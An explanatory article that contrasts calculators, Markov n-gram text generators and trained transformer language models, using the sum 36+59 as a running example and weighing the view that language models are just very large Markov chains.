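# How trained language models differ from calculators and Markov text generators

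## How a calculator, a Markov text generator and a trained network each produce an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads a passage, computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies this way. The model computes the probabilities with a mathematical function that contains billions of numbers called parameters. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the function predicts a very large body of text well.

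Language models are often compared to two older machines, calculators and Markov text generators. Like a language model, a calculator takes in symbols and outputs symbols. It follows a procedure that somebody wrote down. A Markov text generator looks up which words followed the last few words in some collection of writing and picks among them at random. A language model performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on its input, as a calculator does, and usually ends with a random draw, as a Markov generator does. Neither comparison is enough to characterize the rule that connects the input to the draw, and most of the disagreement about language models is about that rule. The input "36+59=" is short enough to follow through all three machines.

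### Adding by a written rule

A calculator adds the way children learn to add on paper, one column at a time from the right. To add 36 and 59, it first adds 6 and 9 to get 15, keeps the 5 as the last digit of the answer and carries the 1 to the tens column. It then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so it displays 95.

Inside the machine every signal has one of two levels, which engineers write as 0 and 1, and many pocket calculators keep each decimal digit as a group of four such bits. In that code 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001. The part that does the adding is the one-bit adder, a handful of logic gates with three inputs: a bit *a* from one number, a bit *b* from the other, and a carry *c* from the position to the right. It has two outputs:

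sum bit = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

carry out = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*))

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, AND gives 1 when both are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is. Together, the formulas give the number of 1s among the three inputs.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 1 |
| three | 1 | 1 |

Four one-bit adders in a row handle one decimal digit. They add 0110 (6) and 1001 (9) to get 1111 (15), which is too large for a decimal digit. A small extra circuit detects any result above nine and adds six. Four bits have sixteen patterns and decimal digits use only ten, so adding six skips the six unused patterns. This turns 1111 into 1 0101, a carry of 1 and the digit 5. In the tens position, the adders add 0011 (3), 0101 (5) and the carry to get 1001 (9).

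A calculator can add 36 and 59 without having the answer, 95, stored in advance. The result in each column depends only on the two digits and the incoming carry, which is always 0 or 1 because even 9 + 9 + 1 is only 19. That leaves 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. If the circuit handles all 200 correctly, any column that receives a correct carry produces a correct digit and passes a correct carry to the next. The units column starts with a carry of 0, so the whole answer is correct.

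This argument holds for numbers of any length. The 200 cases cover all 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers that an eight-digit calculator accepts. The calculator shows an error when a sum has nine digits because its hardware has no room for the ninth. An engineer can extend it to longer numbers by adding more copies of the same circuit.

A hand-specified algorithm is a procedure in which a person wrote every step. It handles every input in its domain and no others. A calculator, for example, can't respond to the words "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" because nobody designed a circuit for them.

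### Choosing the next word from a table

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who devised it, counted how often vowels and consonants followed one another in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. A vowel was about five times as likely after a consonant (66 per cent) as after another vowel (13 per cent). He presented the results to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg on January 23, 1913, according to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013). Markov was interested in probability theory and did not generate any text.

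In 1948, Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, generated text in which each word depended on the one before. He opened a book at random and noted a word, then opened the book elsewhere, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word that followed it. He then repeated the search with that new word. Aalto University's online course chapter *Markov Chains and n-gram Models* reprints a sample made this way, which begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", and an another in which he chose words only by their overall frequency, which begins "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT". The sample in which each word depended on the previous one is still nonsense, but several words at a stretch could pass for English.

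A computer can do the same from stored counts. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last *n*−1 tokens in a corpus, a collection of text. A token is the unit that a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. A bigram model (*n* = 2) uses only the previous token, and a trigram model (*n* = 3) uses the previous two. A trigram model estimates the probability of a token after a given pair by dividing the number of times the corpus contains all three in a row by the number of times it contains the pair (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*).

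Suppose the whole corpus consists of five lines, with each number and each sign as one token:

24+59=83
24+59=83
12+59=71
36+12=48
95+3=98

Counting every run of three tokens within a line gives the complete trigram table.

| Last two tokens | Next token | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + | 59 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 + | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 + | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 95 + | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| + 59 | = | 3 | 1 |
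| + 12 | = | 1 | 1 |
| + 3 | = | 1 | 1 |
| 59 = | 83 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 59 = | 71 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 12 = | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 = | 98 | 1 | 1 |

Given the input "36+59=", the program finds the table entry for the last two tokens, "59" and "=". It draws a random number between 0 and 1, then prints 83 if the number is below 0.667 and 71 if it is above. The correct answer, 95, has probability zero. If the draw is 0.41, the output is "36+59=83". The 36 has no influence on the result because it is four tokens before the answer, and the table uses only the previous two.

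Mark V. Shaney, a program that ran at Bell Labs in the 1980s, worked this way. Rob Pike designed it, Bruce Ellis wrote it around Don Mitchell's Markov chain code, and they fed it messages from a Usenet discussion group for single people. The program listed every three-word sequence in the messages. To write a post, it started with two words, added a third that had followed them somewhere in the messages, and repeated the step with the latest two words. Its posts included the sentence "I spent an interesting evening recently with a grain of salt." Some readers thought Shaney was a real person. A person had written each three-word sequence in the posts, but the way the program joined them made the posts odd.

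With more context, a Markov text generator chooses words that fit together better, but it also copies more from its corpus. In the Aalto University chapter, the corpus is three sentences that name the capitals of Finland, Sweden and Norway. A bigram model chooses the capital based only on the word "is", so after "The capital of Finland is" it is as likely to give Stockholm or Oslo as Helsinki. A trigram model uses "Finland is" and always gives Helsinki. But once it has picked a country, each later step has only one possible continuation, so the only complete sentences it can produce are the three in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin report the same effect at a larger scale. Their 4-gram model of Shakespeare produced the line "It cannot be but so", which is from *King John*. In the complete works, "It cannot be" has only six continuations, one of them a full stop.

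### What happens when the table has no entry

A 5-gram model would take all four tokens of "36+59=" into account, as the sum seems to need, but the corpus never contains them in a row. Both counts in the ratio are therefore zero, and the program can't calculate a probability. Even when a context does occur, raw counts give probability zero to any continuation that never follows it in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus that contains *ruby* and *slippers* but never the two together.

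The remedy is smoothing, a rule for giving probability to sequences that the corpus does not contain. The simplest version adds one to every count. Suppose the vocabulary has 201 tokens: the whole numbers from 0 to 198 (the largest sum of two two-digit numbers) and the two signs. After "59 =" the trigram table then gives 83 a probability of (2+1)/(3+201), about 1.5 per cent, and 71 about 1 per cent. The number 95 rises from zero to 1/204, about half a per cent, but so does every other token that never followed "59 =", including 94, 7 and the plus sign. Together, these tokens now have nearly 98 per cent of the probability.

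The same thing happens with real text, though the effect is smaller than in the toy corpus. When Jurafsky and Martin apply add-one smoothing to 9,332 sentences from users of a restaurant-information system, the probability of *to* after *want* falls from 0.66 to 0.26. They consider the method too crude for modern n-gram models.

Back-off is a second remedy. If the long context has no count, the program drops the oldest token and looks up the shorter context. In "stupid backoff", a version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, each such step multiplies the score by a fixed number, and 0.4 has worked well. The 5-gram count for "36+59=" is zero, so the program drops the 36 and looks up "+ 59 =". The next token there was 83 two times out of three, so 83 scores 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. For 95, the correct answer, the program has to drop all four tokens and use only how often 95 occurs anywhere.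 It occurs once in 25 tokens, as one of the numbers to add in the line 95+3=98, so it scores 0.4⁴ × 1/25, or about 0.001. Back-off thus gives the wrong answer a score about 260 times that of the right one.

A related method, interpolation, takes a weighted average of the estimates from long and short contexts. Programmers usually fit the weights to a separate piece of text instead of choosing them by hand. But they still choose the form of the average, and they still assume that a shorter context is the best substitute for a longer one. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary prose, but in a sum the shorter context leaves out one of the two numbers.

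### Why a bigger corpus does not close the gap

A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ possible sequences of length *n*. For 10,000 words, the Aalto University chapter gives 100 million pairs, a trillion triples, and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) sequences of four. But a corpus of *N* tokens contains at most *N* sequences of any given length, because each starts at a different token. Each extra word of context multiplies the size of the table by 10,000, while the corpus stays the same size.

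Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 tokens and 29,066 different words in Shakespeare's works. Those words could form about 844 million pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, so the works can contain at most about one in every 790 billion of the possible four-word sequences. The same chapter mentions n-gram systems that search 5 trillion tokens. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, a corpus of that size can contain at most one in 2,000 of the possible four-word sequences and one in 20 million of the possible five-word sequences.

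There are far too many sensible sequences to store in a table, even though most possible sequences are gibberish and need no counts. For example, 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers fit an eight-digit calculator. Each pair makes a sensible addition question with one right answer, so a table would need an entry for every pair.

### Letting similar words share evidence

An n-gram model treats words as unrelated labels. *Cat* is as different from *dog* as it is from *of*, and 36 is as different from 35 as it is from *Helsinki*. The model therefore can't apply what the corpus shows about one word to any other. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) set out to change this in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, and current language models still use the paper's basic idea.

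"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" (Bengio et al., 2003) gives every word in the vocabulary a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and uses a neural network to compute the probability of the next word from the vectors of the preceding ones. Training adjusts the vectors and the network together. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors, and the network is a smooth function, so a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output. In the paper's example, a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should give nearly the same probability to "A dog was running in a room", because *dog* is close to *cat*, *running* to *walking* and *room* to *bedroom*. Six of the seven words in the first sentence have a close partner of this kind. Swapping them in every combination gives 64 sentences, and training on one of them raises the probability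 of the other 63.

The network also needs far fewer parameters than a table of word sequences. Bengio and colleagues point out that fully modelling ten-word sequences from a 100,000-word vocabulary would take about 10⁵⁰ free parameters. In their network, the number grows only in proportion to the size of the vocabulary and to the length of the context. By their formula, the network they trained on news text, with a vocabulary of 17,964 words and a context of five words, had about 12 million parameters. The corresponding table of six-word sequences would have more than 10²⁵ cells.

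They measured the gain in perplexity, the standard measure of language models. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to each word of a new text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, their best system scored 252 and the best n-gram model 312. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the scores were 109 and 117. Both of their best systems averaged the network's probabilities with those of a trigram model. The network alone got as low as 268 on the Brown corpus, still well below the best n-gram model's score, and the improvement from mixing suggests that networks and n-gram models make errors in different places.

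These gains are moderate and concern prose. The researchers replaced all numerals in the news text with special symbols before training, so the network could not have seen the numbers in a sum. Similarity between vectors probably would not have been enough for arithmetic anyway. If 36 has a vector close to that of 35, training on "35+59=94" will raise the probability of 94 after "36+59=". This kind of generalization is useful for words like *cat* and *dog*, but in addition the answer must change by exactly one when an input does. A network that gets sums right must therefore do something more specific with its vectors than treat neighbours alike.

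### What a language model computes

Current language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains them unusually plainly in his working notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), which he warns may contain errors. The steps below follow his outline, with the sum as input.

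The program first splits the text into tokens, here "36", "+", "59" and "=", though some systems would split the numbers into single digits. Each token has a vector, as in the 2003 network, but a much longer one. The program adds a second vector for the token's position, so that 36 in first place is represented differently from 36 in third.

Attention then lets each position draw a weighted mix of information from earlier positions and from itself. For the equals sign, the program multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix of parameters to get a "query", and multiplies the vector at every available position by another matrix to get a "key". The product of the query with each key is a score, and the exponentials of the scores, scaled to add up to one, are the weights. Suppose the scores for the four tokens are 2, 0, 2 and 0 (these are invented; in a real model they follow from the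 parameters). The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 1, which give weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06, so the equals sign would receive information mainly from 36 and 59. Shalizi observes that statisticians have known this operation since 1964 as kernel smoothing, an average that gives more weight to more similar items. He thinks "attention" is a misleading name, since every position gets some weight. A transformer performs many such averages in parallel, each with its own matrices.

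The feed-forward layer, which comes after attention, is a small network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The non-linear function lets the layer respond only when two features are both present, whereas the averaging in attention can only blend existing values. The program then repeats the attention and feed-forward layers, dozens of times in large models, with different parameters each time, so that later layers operate on the results of earlier ones.

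At the end, the program turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, then appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The model can take into account only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so it is formally a Markov chain with an immense number of possible states.

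When the network runs, it has no access to its training text. Shalizi put the size of such systems at between a billion and a hundred billion parameters, far too few to store their training corpora, so the program cannot look up what followed "59 =" as Mark V. Shaney could. Nor is any step specific to addition. The network performs the same multiplications, in the same order, on "36+59=" and on any four-token fragment about Finland. A large current model almost always outputs 95, and it does so because of the values of its parameters.

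### How training sets the parameters

Those values start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes probabilities for the next token. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

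Suppose the text contains "36+59=95" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only three tokens: 95, 85 and 83. A half-trained network gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The highest probability goes to 85, which is the result of forgetting to carry the 1. The loss for the correct token, 95, is −ln 0.245, or 1.41.

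The next step is to find which way each score should move. The algorithm of Bengio and colleagues calculates this as 1 minus the probability for the token that actually came next, and 0 minus the probability for every other token. Here that gives +0.755 for 95, −0.665 for 85 and −0.090 for 83. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, they would become 1.755, 1.335 and −0.090. The probability of 95 would rise to 0.55 and the loss would fall to 0.60.

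Training cannot move the scores directly, because they are results of the computation. It moves the parameters that produced them. Working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, the program finds for each parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter alone shifted slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

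new value = old value − learning rate × slope

Bengio and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.001. The program then moves to the next piece of text, and for a large model it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

When an n-gram program processes "36+59=95", it adds one to the counts for those tokens in that order and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. A gradient step on the same line changes matrices that the network also uses to process "36+58=", "The capital of Finland is" and all other text, so it may improve or worsen the answers there. Over the whole of training, the parameters settle where these competing changes roughly balance, which favours arrangements that help predict many lines over those that help with only one. Such an arrangement could be a procedure for carrying, a rough sense of how large the answer should be, or a store of the most common sums. Training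 favours each of these to the extent that it predicts the text, including its errors, so a corpus full of "36+59=94" would train the network towards 94. Experiments are needed to determine which of them a given network has learned, and some have traced the circuits that carry out addition.

Developers usually add two more training stages. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, selected set of texts, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them (for a sum, a program can check the result), and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Both stages change the parameters but not the sequence of operations described above.

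### The three machines side by side

| | Calculator | Markov text generator | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the behaviour | Engineers, who specify every step | People choose the corpus, the value of *n* and the smoothing rule; counting supplies the probabilities | People choose the design, the training text and the loss; gradient descent sets the parameters |
| What the machine stores | Adding circuits and the digits in use | Counts of token sequences from the corpus | Parameters, without a copy of the corpus |
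| What it computes at run time | A digit and a carry for each column | A look-up, a division and a random draw | Vectors, weighted mixes and feed-forward layers, then a probability for every token and usually a random draw |
| How it handles an unseen input | The same column rules apply, up to the number of digits the hardware holds | Smoothing or back-off substitutes evidence from shorter sequences | The same function applies, with parameters that other inputs have shaped |
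| Whether the answer is exact | Yes, for whole-number sums within range | Only if the corpus supplies the right token and the draw lands on it | Often right, with no guarantee in the mechanism |
| Result for "36+59=" | 95 | 83 or 71, with the five-line corpus and *n* = 3 | Whichever token the trained parameters favour, in large current models almost always 95 |

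## The view that a language model is a very large Markov text generator

A language model and a Markov text generator both write by drawing one token after another at random. Some people conclude that they are the same kind of machine and differ only in size. A mathematical result supports this view, and popular descriptions of language models as parrots, blurry images or library catalogues rest on similar ideas.

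### The formal result

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any language model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed context window is equivalent to a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state, so a single token is too little to serve as the state of a language model. Zekri (2025) uses the example "I am the danger" in seminar slides also titled *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. The probability that a model gives to "danger" depends on the whole text "I am the", not just on the word "the". The state is therefore all the text in the context window, and each new token produces the next state.

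*Transformers as Markov processes*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, uses published pseudocode to check whether a GPT-type transformer is a Markov chain. It is one because the program cuts off any text that does not fit in the context window, so that text can't affect the next token, and because it uses the same parameters at every step. If the states are single tokens instead of whole windows, the model is a Markov chain of order *K*, where *K* is the length of the context window, because the next token depends on the last *K* tokens. This puts it in the same mathematical class as an n-gram model with *n* = *K* + 1.

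If the vocabulary has *T* tokens, the number of possible texts of up to *K* tokens is

*T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᴷ = *T*(*T*ᴷ − 1)/(*T* − 1)

The transition matrix has a row and a column for each of these texts, and each cell holds the probability of going from the row's text to the column's text in one step. Most cells are zero because the program adds one token at a time, which gives each text only *T* possible successors.

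### A chain with fourteen states

Zekri and colleagues illustrate the result with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. This gives two texts of one token, four of two tokens and eight of three, for a total of 14 states. The matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 cells. Each state has two possible successors, so only 28 cells, one in seven, can be nonzero.

| Present text | Possible next texts | What the program does |
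|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 or 01 | Appends a token |
| 01 | 010 or 011 | Appends a token |
| 010 | 100 or 101 | Deletes the oldest token, then appends one |
| 000 | 000 or 001 | Deletes the oldest token, then appends one |

They then trained a small transformer on 40 digits, in which each new digit was 0 if the sum of the previous three was even and 1 if it was odd. They could read off the trained network's entire transition matrix by giving it all 14 texts as input. According to Zekri's slides, this network has 12,688 parameters, far more than the 28 numbers it has to produce. A table of those numbers would be simpler than the network, but for a large model the table would have far more entries than the model has parameters.

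### What the chain does in the long run

A text in the toy model grows until it fills the three-token window and then stays that length, so the chain visits each of the six shorter states at most once. It can keep moving among the eight full-length states forever. A stationary distribution assigns each state a probability such that one more step leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zekri and colleagues prove that a language model has exactly one stationary distribution, and that the chain approaches it whatever the prompt was.

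The reason is that the formula that turns scores into probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero, so every token always has some chance. Starting from any full window, the program can therefore write any other string of *K* tokens in *K* steps, though usually with a tiny probability. If the toy rule were followed exactly, it would split the eight full-length states into four separate loops. 000 leads back to itself, and so does 111. 010 and 101 alternate, and 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow one another in a circle. A machine that never broke the rule would stay in the loop it started in. The trained network occasionally breaks it, which connects the loops and leaves a single long-run distribution. In the experiment, this distribution gave nearly equal probability to the states that had occurred in training.

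How fast the influence of the prompt fades depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from one full-length state to another in *K* steps. After *n* steps, the probability of any state differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊*n*/*K*⌋ − 1)

where ⌊*n*/*K*⌋ is *n*/*K* rounded down. Temperature changes ε, because the program divides the scores by the temperature before it takes exponentials. The following table assumes two tokens with scores of 2 and 0.

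| Temperature | Probability of the less likely token | Probability of drawing it three times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.0000000000001 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The toy network behaved this way, reaching its stationary distribution after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, it had not done so after a million steps.

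Zekri and colleagues use these results to explain two familiar faults of language models. High temperatures make text incoherent, which fits well with a chain on which the prompt soon has no influence. Their suggestion that models fall into repetitive loops when they reach the stationary distribution is less convincing. A chain at that distribution still moves at random, and loops are typical of low temperatures, where the toy network did not reach it. Getting stuck in a small group of states seems a better explanation for the loops.

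The bound on convergence speed is almost useless in practice for a real model. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, which gives about 10⁹⁶²⁸ full-length states. The probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the formula guarantees nothing for any text a computer could write. Shalizi expected such a distribution in notes that predate the proof, and also warns that convergence may be too slow to matter.

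### Smoothing across contexts

Shalizi gives the most persuasive version of the Markov view. To a first approximation, he says, a language model finds the training contexts most similar to the recent words and draws the next word from those that followed them. An n-gram program does this with exact matches, and uses a shorter context when it finds none. A network instead uses similar contexts. It has no training text to search, so it does this implicitly through its parameters, which Shalizi calls a complicated kind of smoothing. He presumes that years of selecting designs by their benchmark scores have adapted this smoothing to the kind of text found online.

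Smoothing across similar contexts explains how a model can continue a sentence that nobody has written before, as the 2003 network did in the example of cats and dogs. But the explanation depends on what counts as similar. By most measures, the contexts most similar to "36+59=" are lines such as "36+58=" and "35+59=", which both continue with 94. To get 95 by smoothing, a network would have to treat "31+64=" as very similar to "36+59=" and "36+58=" as much less similar. A measure of similarity that did this for every pair of numbers would already have to include addition.

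### Compressed text

A program that predicts text can also compress it, since a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. In the earlier training example, the probability of 95 rose from 0.245 to 0.55, which reduces the storage it needs from 2.0 bits to 0.9. So training a network to predict its corpus is the same as training it to compress the corpus.

Shalizi proposes an experiment with Lempel-Ziv, the method behind gzip, which compresses text by building a dictionary of recurring sequences. He would give it as much memory as a large language model uses for its parameters, run it over the same corpus, convert its code lengths into probabilities and install it in a chatbot. Given enough data, Lempel-Ziv compresses a very broad class of sources as well as any method can, so he expects its perplexity to be comparable to the language model's, though he allows that even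 the web may not be enough data. He is more curious about how it would compare in other respects. If the chatbot answered questions about as well as current ones do, the case for the Markov view would be much stronger. The closest attempt he knows of, by Delétang and colleagues in 2023, used ordinary gzip, which has far less memory.

The best-known version of the compression idea is a *New Yorker* article from February 2023 by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, which compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine detail from an image. In Willison's (2023) summary of the comparison, the model compresses a vast amount of information, loses much of it, and fills the gaps by grammatical interpolation. On this view, errors are unsurprising because the same process fills every gap, whether or not the result is true. Shalizi likewise remarks that a model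 does nothing different when it makes something up.

Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, argues that a language model is more like frozen concentrate than a blurry JPEG of the web. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In its account, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generation adds it back. New wording is therefore desirable in the model's output, because that output is meant to be a fresh sample, though it would be a defect in a copy of the web.

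The same post introduces Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given string. A program that loops through all pairs of two-digit numbers and adds them is much shorter than a list of the 8,100 sums. A highly compressed form of a text may therefore be a procedure that generates it, so describing a model as compressed text does not settle whether its parameters hold fragments, rules or both.

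### A catalogue that writes

The cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, a way for people to pass on what others have learned. On this view, a model is much more like a library catalogue than a mind. Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans argued for this view in *Science* in 2025. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), written to accompany that article, recommends it as the best way to think about these systems.

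In Shalizi's account, prompting a model is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. He says "something like" because the model generates new text, though it can reproduce some passages word for word. He also stresses how much the library contains. The training data probably includes websites that collect university problem sets with their solutions, for example, so a surprising answer may come from a page that few people remember.

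Catalogues are useful and have changed how people work, so this comparison, unlike Chiang's image, doesn't suggest that the technology is a poor copy of something better. It is weaker as an account of how a model works. Zekri and colleagues put GPT-3's training text at about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Even if every token had been a complete sum, the text could have covered at most one in 20,000 of the pairs of numbers that an eight-digit calculator accepts. A model that correctly adds other pairs can't be retrieving the answers from its training text. Shalizi himself thinks someone should test how far the analogy holds.

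### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that transformers go beyond n-gram models, which usually take account of at most five preceding words, and that transformer output can seem coherent over several paragraphs. They argue that readers supply this coherence. A language pairs forms with meanings, but training text consists only of forms. When people talk, they have intentions, share background knowledge and picture each other's state of mind, and they bring the same habits to reading any text, even if no person wrote it. Because training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, the authors conclude that the model's output can't express any. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms combined in the training data.

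Some readers took Mark V. Shaney for a person, which supports this part of the argument. Bender and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, and they take the results as proof that the models had relied on those cues.

Their premise, the absence of a listener, is a good reason to deny that a model has communicative intent. It is a much weaker reason to deny that a model has any representation of the world, which they do in the same sentence, and it has no bearing on whether the output consists of stitched-together sequences. A calculator has no intentions either, but its answer of 95 is correct whoever reads it. Mark V. Shaney did literally stitch sequences together. Whether a transformer does so is a question about its mechanism, which researchers have to answer by examining the network's internals or testing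 its output.

Training has also changed since 2021 because reinforcement learning from people's scores brings in readers' reactions. This doesn't meet the standard for intent that Bender and colleagues propose, which is whether the system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. But that standard concerns responsibility, so inspecting the parameters can't settle whether a system meets it.

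### From "is a Markov chain" to "works like a table"

The theorem puts language models and n-gram models in one class, but this does not mean that they work the same way. Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² cells in GPT-3's transition matrix that can be nonzero. Each of the 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens is an example of at most one transition, so the training text contained at most one in 2 × 10⁹⁶²⁰ of the possible transitions. An n-gram program trained on that text would have a count of zero for practically the entire matrix.

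GPT-3 nevertheless assigns a probability to each of these transitions. It computes the probabilities as needed instead of storing the matrix that describes its behavior. As Zekri's slides point out, the matrix is too large for anyone to store, but a single run of the network produces any row. The network computes every row from the same 175 billion parameters.

The definition of a Markov chain also doesn't require the rows to be related. With a window of four tokens and the earlier vocabulary of 201 numbers and signs, we could give 95 a probability of 1 in the row for "36+59=" and fill the rows for all other sums correctly too. We could also give 83 a probability of 1 in every row, or choose the numbers at random. Each of these matrices defines a Markov chain, so we can't tell from the theorem which of them a trained network resembles.

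A pocket calculator is also a Markov chain. Its circuits have a finite number of configurations, and once the user has pressed the keys, each configuration determines the next. Transition probabilities in a Markov chain can be anything from 0 to 1, and a calculator's are all 0 or 1. When it adds 36 and 59, it passes through a state in which the 5 is in the ones place, the carry is 1, and the digits 3 and 5 have yet to be added. With probability 1, the next state has 95 on the display. This does not mean that the calculator looks up sums in a record of earlier sums. The chain describes the order of the states, but explaining why the answer is correct requires the rule for adding each column and carrying.

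The calculator's chain lacks a unique stationary distribution because the display keeps whatever answer it reaches. A language model that always picks the most probable token can lack one for the same reason. The result about long-run behavior therefore depends on the random draw at the end of each step and has little to do with the computation before it.

Shalizi contrasts two reactions to language models, "It's Just a Markov Model" and "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model!?!!?!" He points out that finite-order Markov models of language are very old, that students write them in a first programming course, and that researchers have long tried refinements such as contexts of variable length. To his knowledge, none of these came close to current language models. Since all these models share the Markov property, it can't explain why current language models do so much better than the earlier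 ones.

It does impose a limit, since some very simple random processes are beyond the exact reach of any chain of finite order.

### A contest with counting

In an experiment in the same paper, Zekri and colleagues directly compared language models with counting. They generated sequences from random three-state Markov chains, wrote the states as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and gave the sequences as prompts to two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. They then compared each model's probabilities for the next number with the true ones. The models were all small by present standards, and their parameters stayed fixed.

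The theory predicts that the error will fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the sequence's length, so quadrupling the length should halve the error. Mistral and Gemma stayed close to this prediction, but the older Llama 2 models departed from it. Chains that are slow to leave the region where they start were harder at first, but their slowness mattered less after about 20 observations.

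The rival method counts how often each state has followed each other state, as a bigram program does. It did about as well as Gemma 2B with three states, but Gemma had a clearly lower error with 700. According to the theory, the error from counting grows with the square root of the number of states, while a language model's error grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 3 states to 700 should therefore multiply the error from counting by about 15 and the language model's error by about 2.4.

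A language model can therefore infer a Markov chain from a short sample better than a table of counts from that sample can. However, the 700-state test probably favoured the language model. The test sequence came from Brownian motion, a random walk in small steps, so what follows state 350 is much like what follows state 351. A network can use what follows one state to estimate what follows nearby states, whereas a table of counts treats each state separately. This advantage would have been smaller if the transition probabilities of the 700 states had been unrelated to each other.

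The theory also estimates that, over training as a whole, halving a model's average error on ordinary text takes four times as many training tokens. The formula has no term for the number of cells in the matrix, and it assumes perfect success on the training text, which no real model achieves. Zekri and colleagues found that larger predicted errors went with lower scores on a standard knowledge test within the Llama and the Gemma families. They had to leave out the effect of dependence between tokens because they lacked access to the training data.

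### When the equivalence needs care

The theorem describes a program that writes without end. Chat models usually produce a special token that makes the surrounding program stop, so a reply ends long before any long-run behaviour could appear. Once the chain leaves a text shorter than the window, which for GPT-3 means up to 2,047 tokens, it never returns to that text. Many programs also discard the least probable tokens before drawing the next one. This sets some transition probabilities to exactly zero, so the argument for a unique stationary distribution no longer holds.

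In a conversation, the user adds text that the model did not generate, and the program may insert instructions or replace old passages with a summary. If the program summarizes by a fixed rule, the process is still a Markov chain, but with a different transition matrix. What the user will type doesn't follow from the text in the window, so the equivalence covers each of the model's replies separately, not the whole conversation.

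Sometimes the conditions hold well and the Markov description is useful. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what happens when a program repeatedly gives a model its own last output, with a fixed instruction to rephrase or translate it and no record of earlier versions, so that each version depends only on the one before. In some runs the text settled into a small set of recurring versions, and in others new sentences kept appearing until the run ended. The temperature and the initial text both affected whether the sentences became more or less varied.

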